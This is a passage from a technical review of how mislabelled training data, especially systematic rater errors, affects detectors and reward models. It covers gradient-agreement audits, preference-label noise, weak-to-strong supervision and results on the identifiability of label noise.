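Jiang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about real errors. They took two correctly labelled collections, Mini-ImageNet with 100 broad classes and Stanford Cars with 196 car models. At ten noise levels from 0% to 80%, they replaced training images with web images wrongly labelled as the same class. For comparison, they flipped labels at random at the same rates. Averaged over the ten levels, the peak accuracy of networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet was 64.9% with web errors and 58.3% with random flips. On Stanford Cars, the figures were 77.7% and 53.8%.

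The two results are compatible because they use different comparisons. Wei and colleagues compared human errors with errors that had the same class-to-class rates, while Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with uniform flips. Also, unlike a flipped label, a web image that shows none of the 196 car models doesn't teach a network to confuse two of them. Web errors can therefore do less damage to test accuracy without being any easier to find.

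Errors that depend on the input may be harder to find than random flips. With random flips, test accuracy rose to a peak and then fell a long way as the network fitted the errors. With web errors it fell much less, and hardly at all on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when the errors come from the web. But test accuracy is only indirect evidence for the order of learning, because the fall would also be small if the network fitted the errors late and they did little harm.

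Their comparison of training methods is more informative about detection. MentorMix, which favours examples with a low loss, raised peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 16.3 points when 50% of the labels were flipped at random, but by only 2.4 points when 50% were web errors. Cheng and colleagues report that treating low-loss examples as correct works well only when the errors do not depend on the input.

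### Rare inputs

An error on a common kind of image is offset by more correct labels than an error on a rare kind. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analyses a model in which an input appears l times among n training examples, representing l very similar images, and receives a separately drawn label each time. Suppose the network memorizes these labels, so that its predictions for the input match their proportions. Liu's lower bound on the resulting test error then grows with (l/n)² times the share of the l labels that are wrong, up to a factor that depends on how common such frequencies are, so errors on frequent inputs do the most harm.

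They are also the easiest to repair. A standard correction assumes a known error rate e and adjusts the labels accordingly. With two classes and the same rate e for both, it replaces the wrong share w among the l labels by

(w − e)/(1 − 2e)

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. For e = 0.3, a wrong share of 0.4 becomes 0.25, but a wrong share of 0.6 becomes 0.75. The correction helps if most of the l labels are right and makes matters worse if most of them are wrong. With five copies, most are wrong 16% of the time. With 101 copies, this happens less than once in 10,000 cases.

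Liu's theorems are about training methods, but a detector that compares an example with similar ones depends on the same kind of vote. That vote isn't possible for an image unlike any other in the training set. Liu adds that rare inputs may also have higher error rates, because people find them harder to recognise. If e is above one half for some input, additional copies only make it more likely that the majority label is wrong.

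### Which errors the audit misses

Li and colleagues broke down the results of the label-swap audit by error type, using vision transformers that had already fitted the wrong labels.

| Labels | Type of error | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, human | class from a different group | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, human | class from the same group | 28% |
| 1,000 species, artificial | random species | 97% |
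| 1,000 species, artificial | related species | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, one human annotator per image | on images that at least 90% of annotators got right | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, one human annotator per image | on images that fewer got right | 11–18% |

Each CIFAR-100 group holds related classes, such as different kinds of tree. The last two rows use CIFAR-10 images that dozens of people had labelled, so Li and colleagues could tell how difficult each image was. They gave each image the label of one annotator chosen at random, which was wrong 5.2% of the time. Images that fewer than 90% of annotators got right received 62% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. Human errors are therefore concentrated on the images where the audit recovers the fewest errors.

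When Li and colleagues audited 500 images per class of CIFAR-100 instead of about 50, the share of same-group errors they recovered rose only from 28% to 34%. The comparison itself probably limits the audit. An image of an oak labelled "maple" looks much like images of real maples, so its gradient pattern may fit both classes almost equally well.

As on CIFAR-10, the audit of the fitted model undercounted the errors on CIFAR-100. It flagged 19.2% of the labels when 41.3% were wrong, though 96% of the flags were correct. After two epochs, the share of flagged labels was close to the true error rate, and the two had a correlation of 0.93 across classes. An early audit can therefore identify the classes with many errors, even if an audit of the fitted model misses most of the individual errors.

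The audit also did worse on web labels than on random flips. On food photographs with 40% of the labels flipped at random, it had an AUC of 0.984 and a precision of 0.95. On a similar collection with labels from web searches, about 19% of which were wrong, its AUC was 0.876 and its precision was 0.74. Confident learning had a slightly higher AUC on the web labels, 0.891, but a precision of only 0.46.

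### Errors with one fixed target

The two species experiments differ in how concentrated the errors are, as well as in how similar the species are. Random errors for a species are spread over the 999 others, while related errors all go to the same one. Two experiments on CIFAR suggest that this concentration alone does not make the audit fail. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each of five classes to one fixed other class, for example from "truck" to "automobile". On CIFAR-100, they changed 40% of the labels in every class to the next class in its group. The audit separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100.

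This is probably because most of the labels are still correct. Of the 500 images in a CIFAR-100 class A, 300 keep their label and 200 carry the label of the partner class B. An A image labelled "B" therefore resembles more images under "A" than under "B", and the class means still favour the correct label. If 60% of the labels had been changed, the numbers would be reversed, and the audit would probably flag the correct labels instead.

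The methods that had matched the audit on scattered errors did much worse here. On CIFAR-100, TracIn had an AUC of 0.709 and confident learning 0.691. Suppose a model has learned how often each label occurs but has not memorized any individual label. It gives an image of class A probability 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", so the loss is 0.51 if the label is right and 0.92 if it is wrong. Small inaccuracies in the predictions can obscure this difference. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, each would have a probability of about 0.004 and a loss of 5.5.

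These artificial errors are consistent only in which wrong label replaces the right one. Li and colleagues chose at random which images to relabel, so about 60% of trucks with any particular appearance should still have the right label. Human errors may not be spread so evenly across appearances, as the example of the dark cats shows. This could explain why the audit separates the artificial errors within groups so well but recovers only 28% of the human ones, although an AUC and a share of recovered errors are not directly comparable. Even with a fixed partner, the AUC for related species was only 0.852.

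### Correct labels that look wrong

The audit also flags correct labels on difficult images. Li and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which they treated as correct, so every flag counted as a false alarm. After two epochs, it flagged 9.0% of the images. It flagged 65% of those that the model still misclassified and 3.6% of the rest. By epoch 40, the share of flagged images had fallen to the 1.0% mentioned earlier.

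The early checkpoints that worked well on CIFAR-10 are less useful when the classes take longer to learn. On the food photographs with web labels, more than half of the labels flagged after two epochs were correct. Using a later checkpoint reduces these false alarms, but it also gives the model time to fit the wrong labels.

False alarms can also affect a whole minority within a class. Suppose 1,000 images have the same correct label, and the gradient patterns of 950 point in one direction while those of the other 50 point in a perpendicular direction. The class mean then has a cosine of 0.999 with each majority pattern but only 0.05 with each minority pattern. If the minority patterns have a cosine of even 0.1 with the mean of another class, a detector that compares class means will flag all 50 images. Removing them would delete the minority from the training set, and average test accuracy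 might hardly change.

The minority could be photographs of a familiar object from an unusual angle, or medical images from a group of patients that the dataset rarely includes. Liu's theorems suggest that such examples need special care, but the theorems are about rare inputs and do not measure effects on groups of people. Comparing each image only with its nearest neighbours would protect the 50 because their labels agree, but it would equally protect 50 similar images that all had the same wrong label.

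### Telling difficult examples from wrong ones

Cheng and colleagues prove that their method, CORES², never flags a correct label as wrong if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, the probability of a random guess among K possible labels. The method keeps an example if the loss for its observed label is below the average loss over all K labels. That average is at least log K, and any label with a probability above 1/K has a loss below log K.

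However, the proof doesn't depend on the label being correct, so its guarantee also applies to wrong labels. With 100 classes, a wrong label passes if the model gives it a probability of more than 1%, which is easy to exceed when one kind of tree is mislabeled as another. To prevent this, CORES² trains the model to make confident predictions, which should leave most wrong labels with almost no probability. But it had the lowest F1 (0.385) of 11 detectors compared on the human labels of CIFAR-100.

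That comparison comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, whose method is meant to distinguish difficult images from mislabelled ones. They began with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy usually falls during training if the label is correct and stays high if the label is wrong. But they show two photographs of harmless moles, one correctly labelled but difficult and the other mislabelled as melanoma, whose entropy curves are almost indistinguishable.

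They solve this by giving the entropy a sign. In each epoch, an image's entropy counts as positive if the model's top prediction matches the label and negative otherwise. The score is the sum over all epochs. A difficult image with a correct label typically starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, while a mislabelled image tends to stay negative.

On images of skin lesions with artificial errors between commonly confused classes, using the sign raised F1 from 0.353 to 0.478 at 10% errors and from 0.637 to 0.799 at 50%. On the human labels of CIFAR-100, the signed score had the highest F1 of the 11 methods, 0.814, compared with 0.792 for a nearest-neighbour method and 0.745 for Area Under the Margin.

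This is the best evidence here that a score can separate difficult examples from wrong ones, but it does so only partly. An F1 of 0.478 means that the method misses many errors, raises many false alarms, or both. The score also depends on the model learning the difficult images, so a correct label on an image it never learns will look like an error. When the model confidently predicts a different class from the label, its entropy is close to zero, so the disagreement adds almost nothing to the score.

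The method also uses the model's predictions throughout training, not gradients, so it does not show that gradient agreement can make the same distinction. Li, Zheng and colleagues restrict the method to images with one definite label and leave ambiguous images and disagreement between annotators to future work. In the CIFAR-10 data with many annotators per image, most human errors were on images that people disagreed about.

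## When wrong labels agree with one another

Gradient agreement measures whether a label fits a pattern that other labels share, not whether that pattern is correct. The distinction hardly matters when errors are scattered, because the correct labels share a pattern and the errors do not. But when annotators follow a rule, the labels it produces also share a pattern, so they increase one another's gradient agreement whether they are right or wrong.

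### Ten comparisons and a preference for length

Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers and always choose the longer one. The longer answer is better in six pairs and worse in four, so four of the ten labels are wrong. The model is again linear, with squared loss and all weights at zero. Each comparison has a quality feature, a length feature and a private feature, all of size 1. Leaving out the private part, the comparisons push the weights on quality and length in these directions:

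right labels: (1, 1), six times
wrong labels: (−1, 1), four times

The mean push is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 on quality, 1 on length and 0.1 on each private feature. The dot products with the mean are therefore

right labels: 0.2 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.3
wrong labels: −0.2 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.9

All ten examples have gradients with a positive dot product with the mean gradient, so a detector like AGRA, which drops examples with a negative cosine, would keep them all. Without the length feature, the dot products would be 0.3 for the correct labels and −0.1 for the wrong ones, and the same detector would find all four errors.

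The mean push has squared length 0.04 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.14, and each single push has squared length 3. Coherence α is then 0.38, and mα is 3.8. If a careful judge corrects the four wrong labels, their directions reverse from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), and the mean push becomes 1 on quality and 0.2 on length. The two components have swapped values, so mα is still 3.8.

A low dot product here identifies the comparisons in which the longer answer is worse, whether their labels are right or wrong. The four wrong labels have a lower dot product than the right ones, but the same four comparisons also have a dot product of 0.9 after the judge corrects them. If the longer answer were worse in six pairs and better in four, the raters' wrong labels would have the higher dot product.

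Individual pairs of comparisons don't distinguish the two labellings any better than the averages do. Under both labellings, two comparisons have a dot product of 2 if they are both among the six or both among the four, and 0 otherwise. In this model, these dot products determine how every loss changes during training, so each comparison has the same loss after every step under both labellings. Early checkpoints therefore don't help here, although they help a lot with scattered errors.

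The two trained models are nevertheless very different. The model trained to fit the raters' labels perfectly has a weight of 0.91 on length and 0.02 on quality, and the model trained on the correct labels has the reverse. If the better of two new answers is the shorter one, the first model scores the longer answer 0.89 points higher, and the second scores the better answer higher by the same margin.

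This symmetry holds only when the two features are equally strong. If the quality feature has size 3, the raters' wrong labels have a dot product of −0.7 and their right ones 2.9, and mα is 1.3 for the raters' labels and 8.3 for the correct labels. If length has size 3 instead, the two values of mα swap. Gradient agreement can therefore favour the correct labels, but only if the model's features already emphasise quality over length.

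### Image labels with one consistent error

Experiments on image labels have mostly used a simpler systematic error, in which images of one class tend to receive the label of another. Rolnick and colleagues found that a network tolerated such errors until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. They also added randomly labelled images from other sources to CIFAR-10. Photographs from CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did, and white noise did not reduce it at all. Wrong labels apparently do the most harm when the same kind of input also appears with correct labels.

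In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) compared random label errors with fully consistent ones. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the consistent errors, they moved each corrupted label to the next class in the list, so every mislabelled cat was labelled a deer. They trained longer at higher error rates so that the network saw the same number of correct labels at every rate. The table shows accuracy on test images.

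| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, consistent | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

To explain the collapse at 50%, they argue that gradients from random errors point in many directions and largely cancel, while gradients from consistent errors add up to a false signal that averaging cannot remove.

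However, at a 50% error rate, as many cats are labelled "deer" as "cat", so any learner faces a tie, including one that only counts the labels on similar images. With random errors at the same rate, the correct label on CIFAR-10 is nine times as frequent as any single wrong one. At lower error rates, where the correct label is the most common under both kinds of error, their effects differ little. At 23%, consistent errors did less harm than random ones, but the runs without errors also differ by one to three points, so small differences mean little.

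The gradient explanation is correct, but at the start of training it amounts to counting labels. If we repeat the earlier calculation with all cat images instead of only dark ones, an image's dot product with the average depends only on how many cat images have the same label. With 33% consistent errors, the dot product is 0.57 for a correct label and 0.23 for a wrong one. With 50% consistent errors, it is 0.40 for both. With 33% random errors, it is −0.06 for a wrong label.

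So even at 33%, consistent errors agree with the average, and a detector that flags negative values would miss them. A detector that ranks the labels could still succeed until the tie. This fits the label-swap audit, which succeeded when 40% of the labels in a class had the same wrong value.

Peng and Jin measured gradients only for random errors, and in a different kind of model. In GPT-2, an untrained language model with 124 million parameters, they replaced words or parts of words with random ones. The average cosine was 0.52 between gradients from correct text and 0.001 between gradients from corrupted text. Word frequencies may account for part of this difference, since ordinary text repeats common words and the replacements were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. They did not measure the gradients of consistent errors, so the claim that their gradients cohere rests on argument,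 and the tie alone would explain the fall in accuracy at 50%.

### True and false rules at equal frequency

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) varied how consistent wrong answers were while keeping their frequency fixed. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems in English, such as factoring and solving equations, each appearing once with a correct derivation and once with an error. In one condition the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

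Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong answer can overstate the trained model's preference for the truth. Suppose the wrong answer can take N forms, and the model gives probability 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5/N to each wrong one. The correct answer is then more probable than any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct answer with the total probability of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the correct answer a share of 50%.

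With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%. With the false rules, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both answers were equally long. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave the correct answer 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with a false rule. Models smaller than these showed no preference for the truth on the main dataset, even with random errors.

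The model therefore modestly preferred correct answers when the errors were scattered, but this preference vanished when equally frequent errors followed a rule. The ten comparisons would lead us to expect this, since a true rule and a false rule both make their examples support one another. Frequency then determines which answer the model prefers. When the false rule supplied 60% of the answers, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, in 90% of pairs.

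One consistent error did not do as well as the correct answer. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct, the correct answer kept a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov cannot explain this exception.

Another experiment tested errors that were only partly predictable. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and a digit in the problem determined which one appeared in the training text. In a model with 474 million parameters, the share of the correct answer fell to 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the wrong answer was chosen at random. But the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the digit selected. Training on these errors may have reduced the model's confidence in the arithmetic without teaching it the false rule.

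Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that models filter out more complicated false rules more strongly. That claim was based on comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. With two false rules instead of one, the correct answer's success rate in these comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its share against all wrong answers together stayed at 48%. These experiments measured the probabilities that trained models assign, not gradients, and almost all of them used artificial mathematics. The models likewise showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

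### What reward models learn from raters

Preference labels have only two values, so a shared bias can produce a tie more easily than in a dataset with many classes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied how reward models respond to wrong preference labels. Wu trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10% to 50% of them. The swaps were random, so the study did not test a bias that raters share.

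Swapping labels had little effect on accuracy on new comparisons, the usual quality check. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 with 30% swapped. The average margin by which the model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one fell much faster. It halved with about 16% of the labels swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger.

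The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If 90% of raters would choose the first answer, the best-fitting margin is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points. Swapping 20% of the labels at random reduces that 90% to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The margin falls by about half, to 1.05 points, but the first answer still scores higher.

A shrinking margin is thus a warning sign of scattered errors, but it would not reveal a shared bias. In the ten comparisons, the model fits the raters' labels with the same margins it would have if trained on the correct labels. On new comparisons of the same kind, it would agree with the raters every time and with a correct judge 60% of the time.

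Wu also found that reward models relied more on length as more labels were swapped. The linear correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50% it fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the answers, reached 0.39. With half the labels swapped, the labels contain no information about which answer raters preferred and do not favour long answers, so the preference for length must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the language model's earlier training. A reward model's preference for long answers therefore does not prove that its raters preferred them.

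The damage depended on which labels were wrong, as well as how many. When Wu swapped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. Asking them to check their own labels may not help much, because participants in a 50-person experiment failed to notice 91% of secretly swapped choices, and many justified an answer they had not chosen.

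Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested errors that do follow a rule. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. When a preference label went against the gender stereotype, they flipped it with some probability. They then trained reward models on these labels and used each one to choose answers for training a chatbot.

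With ordinary neural reward models, the chatbot recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the share of flipped labels rose. Its film recommendations also became more stereotypical, although the biased labels concerned only jobs. The reward models had learned the rule behind the flipped labels rather than memorizing each one, and they applied it to a new subject.

By contrast, chatbots trained with a reward computed as a weighted sum of scores for 89 described behaviours changed little as the bias in the labels increased. One score recorded whether the chatbot treated people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited. This may be because, according to the last-layer formula, gradients can share a component only along features that the model has. With no feature for the stereotype, the flipped labels would behave much like scattered errors. Removing the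 length feature from the ten comparisons has the same effect.

Choosing features in this way works only against biases that the chosen features leave out. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted their behaviour scores to judgements by the language model Gemma 3, which they had instructed with a document that discourages flattery. The fitted reward still gave flattery a positive weight. They could see and reverse this weight because flattery was one of the described behaviours, but they recognised the mistake from the behaviour's description, not from the labels.

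### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Whether wrong labels agree therefore depends on both the labels and the model that learns from them. Researchers can study this more closely in experiments where a weak model labels data for a stronger one, because the weak model's mistakes are neither random nor designed by the experimenter.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained small language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models from the same family on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels the student recovered. For example, if the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% with the supervisor's labels has recovered half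 of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Results were much poorer for reward models.

The students did copy some of their supervisor's mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, which is impossible unless they shared some of its errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so the fall must have come from learning patterns in the errors rather than memorizing individual labels.

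Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks and 5 more in reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels. On language tasks, choosing when to stop by agreement with the supervisor's labels lost 10 of those 15 points.

The clearest test of what students copy comes from Burns and colleagues, who trained two linear classifiers on science questions, using a fixed list of features from a language model. The supervisor used only the first few features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

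They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student reached about the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, so it removed the scattered errors but kept the systematic ones.

The same contrast appeared when they trained whole language models and changed only which labels were wrong. At equal error rates, students did well when the flipped labels were random. When the flipped labels belonged to the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. Almost any language model can detect length, which is one reason to expect reward models to learn a rater's preference for it.

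More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this result. Their students had not learned to predict the judgements of small language models before the experiment, but models trained on human text have had much practice predicting what people will say, so they may copy human errors more easily. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits its labels should also eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly.

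Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor, reduced the copying. With this term, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks. Like early-learning regularization, the term relies on the model's own predictions being mostly right. The research group EleutherAI also found that students outperform their supervisors, using models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on 21 language datasets. Of the training changes it tried, only a version of the confidence term showed signs of helping consistently.

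Later work tries to explain which errors a student will copy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is only 70% accurate. This is possible if the two have different knowledge, so the paper measures how similar their answers are, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for simple models that a student can outperform its teacher if its regularization suits the task better, or if its earlier training supplies features that the teacher lacks.

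Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a student that finds the best fit to its labels among the functions it can represent. Split the supervisor's error into a part e₁ that the student can represent and a perpendicular part e₂ that it cannot. Then, in mean squared error,

supervisor's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²
student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

where A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so it beats the supervisor when ‖e₂‖² is larger than A. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen, for instance, if A is 2 and the supervisors' error splits into parts of 1 and 4, with the student inheriting the smaller part in the first situation and the larger in the second.

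By this formula, a student that can represent more functions inherits at least as much of the error. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger language models copied fewer mistakes, but the formula assumes squared loss, unlimited data and a learner whose output is linear in the labels. Burns and colleagues trained networks briefly on limited data, where the patterns a model learns easily matter more than the ones it could represent.

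A preference for length is easy to learn and to represent, so on either account a student would probably inherit it. For less obvious errors, someone who does not know the correct answers cannot tell which part of a supervisor's error the student will keep. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data is not always enough to determine this, but that a small number of correct labels can be.

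## What observed labels alone cannot settle

In the ten comparisons of the previous section, gradient agreement could have favoured the correct labels if the quality feature had been stronger. A more general argument does not depend on the features at all:

1. The gradient of an example depends on its input, its observed label and the model's parameters, and on nothing else.
2. The parameters at each step depend on the starting parameters, the inputs, the observed labels and random choices such as the order of the batches.
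3. Imagine two worlds with the same inputs and observed labels but different true labels. If training starts from the same parameters and uses the same random choices, every gradient is the same in both worlds at every step.
4. Such worlds are possible for any dataset. In one, raters chose the longer answers because they were better, and in the other, only because they were longer.
5. A detector that uses only gradients flags the same labels in both worlds. If a label is right in one world and wrong in the other, the detector misjudges it in one of them.
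6. No statistic of the gradients can therefore show which world is real without a further assumption about how observed labels relate to true ones.

The same argument applies to the loss, the margin, confident learning and the label-swap audit, because none of them uses the true labels either. Collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't help, since those labels can also be the same in both worlds. In the extreme case, the labels that are right in one world are exactly those that are wrong in the other, so a detector with an AUC of 0.95 in one has an AUC of 0.05 in the other.

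The two worlds need not be equally plausible. If 99 similar photographs have the label "cat" and one has the label "dog", either the "dog" label is wrong or the other 99 are. Most people would suspect the "dog" label, but only because they expect annotators to recognise most cats, and that expectation does not come from the labels.

### Three explanations for the same labels

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) gives a small example in which 70% of the observed labels are positive and two different sets of error rates explain this equally well. The table restates the example in terms of answer length, as cases A and B, and adds a case C. Raters have judged 100 similar comparisons and chosen the longer answer in 70.

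| Case | Longer answer is better in | Raters' mistakes | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 comparisons | 30 of these 100 | all 30 labels for the shorter answer |
| B | 70 comparisons | 7 of these 70, and 7 of the other 30 | 7 labels for each answer |
| C | 45 comparisons | none of these 45, but 25 of the other 55 | 25 of the 70 labels for the longer answer |

In case A, a detector should flag every label for the shorter answer. In case C, all of those labels are right, and some of the labels for the longer answer are wrong. A reward model that fits the labels exactly scores the longer answer 0.85 points higher in all three cases.

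The raters in case C choose the better answer more often than not, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. But all their mistakes favour the longer answer, so most labels do too, even though the shorter answer is usually better.

### How much error is unavoidable

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, derive a lower bound on error from this ambiguity. They consider two classes, positive and negative, and assume that for every input the chances of mislabelling a positive example and a negative one add up to at most ρ, where ρ < 1. Under this assumption, for any method that learns only from observed labels, and any number of those labels, there is a problem on which the method's expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least ρ/16.

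The proof constructs two worlds, each with some inputs that are always positive, some always negative and some uncertain. With ρ = 0.4, the uncertain inputs are positive 62.5% of the time in the first world and 37.5% in the second. Annotators mislabel a fifth of the uncertain positives in the first world and a fifth of the uncertain negatives in the second, so half of the observed labels on these inputs are positive in both. The best prediction differs between the worlds, but a method that uses only the observed labels cannot determine which world produced them.

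This is a worst case, and the guaranteed loss is modest, at 2.5 percentage points for ρ = 0.4. Im and Grigas also prove that ordinary training on the wrong labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes as the data grows. The two bounds, which they describe as matching, match only in being proportional to ρ. The upper bound is 48 times the lower one and is uninformative once ρ exceeds a third. They also refer to the average noise rate in their abstract, whereas ρ is a cap on the sum of the two error rates.

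The ambiguity arises only if annotators mislabel positives and negatives at different rates. If the two rates are equal at a given input, and below one half, the more common label there is still more likely to be the true one. Inattention might cause mistakes at equal rates, but a preference for longer answers causes more mistakes when the shorter answer is better.

Observed labels can fail to determine the best classifier even when errors do not depend on the input. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, assume that the chance of error depends only on the true class and that we know how common each true class is. If the error rates are unknown, the observed labels determine the best classifier only when there are exactly two classes and both are equally common.

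For example, suppose that 20% of messages are spam and 30% contain a link. Annotators label 40% of the messages with a link as spam, and 20% of the others. At least two explanations fit all these figures. If annotators mislabel a tenth of both the spam and the legitimate messages, then 37.5% of the messages with a link are spam, and the best guess for such a message is "legitimate". If they instead mislabel half of the spam and a fifth of the legitimate messages, then two thirds of the messages with a link are spam, and the best guess is "spam".

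A formula from the proof shows why equal classes are an exception. Let p be the true share of spam, p′ the share of messages labelled "spam", and e the rate at which annotators label legitimate messages as spam. The best classifier predicts "spam" for messages of a given kind if the share of them labelled "spam" is above

(p′ + e(2p − 1)) / (2p)

In the example, this threshold is 0.50 for e = 0.1 and 0.35 for e = 0.2, and the observed 40% lies between them. If p is one half, the formula no longer depends on e.

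Preference data don't qualify for the exception if raters favour longer answers, even when the two answers appear in random order. Random order makes the better answer equally likely to come first or second, but the exception also requires errors that don't depend on the input. These raters err towards whichever answer is longer, so their errors depend on the input.

For three or more equally common classes, the theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because methods for estimating error rates usually make an assumption that excludes the pair of explanations used in the proof. The proof obtains the second explanation by exchanging three of the true classes in a cycle, so if most cats have the label "cat" in one explanation, most of them have a wrong label in the other. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), for example,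 assumes that each label is more likely on examples of its own class than on those of any other class, and that errors depend only on the class.

### When the most common label is right

The assumption behind most detectors is that, among similar inputs, the correct label is the most common one. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how far it holds with a quantity they call relative signal strength. For two classes it is

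(observed share of one label − ½) / (true share of that label − ½)

or 0 if this is negative. In the table's cases it is 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A value of 0 means that the most common observed label differs from the most likely true one.

Let ε be the share of inputs whose signal strength is at or below a chosen positive level. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method has an excess error of at least ε(K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. If the model can represent the best classifier for the observed labels, ordinary training that ignores the label errors has an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. With two classes and unlimited data, therefore, no method can reduce the worst-case excess error of ordinary training by more than half.

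They also show that if the true label of every input is certain, the best classifier for the observed labels is also the best for the true ones exactly when the correct label is the most common observed label for every input. With ten classes, this is possible even if almost 90% of the labels are wrong. If the true labels are uncertain, the guarantee holds for every task only if the errors are symmetric at every input. The true label is often uncertain when raters compare two decent answers, so raters who are usually right can still produce a misleading majority, as in case C.

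The assumption holds well for photographs. Even for the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label differs from the correct one for at most 4% of images. They got this figure by comparing a classifier trained on the human labels with one trained on the correct labels, so the same check can't be done on a dataset whose correct labels are unknown.

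Systematic errors violate the assumption wherever the raters' rule produces most of the labels. This can happen even when the overall error rate is low, as with the dark photographs of cats.

### When similar inputs or good features help

If similar inputs have the same true label, the labels of an example's neighbours are extra evidence about its own true label. Liu, Cheng and Zhang make this assumption precise by requiring that an example and its two nearest neighbours share a true label and have the same error probabilities. They cite earlier measurements in which more than 99% of examples met this condition when the features came from a model trained on correct labels, and roughly 80% did when the features were weaker.

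However, people also tend to make the same mistake on similar inputs. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological evidence for this tendency and builds a training method on it by assuming that similar inputs have similar error probabilities. The assumption makes error rates easier to estimate, but it also implies that the neighbours of a mislabelled example are likely to have the same wrong label.

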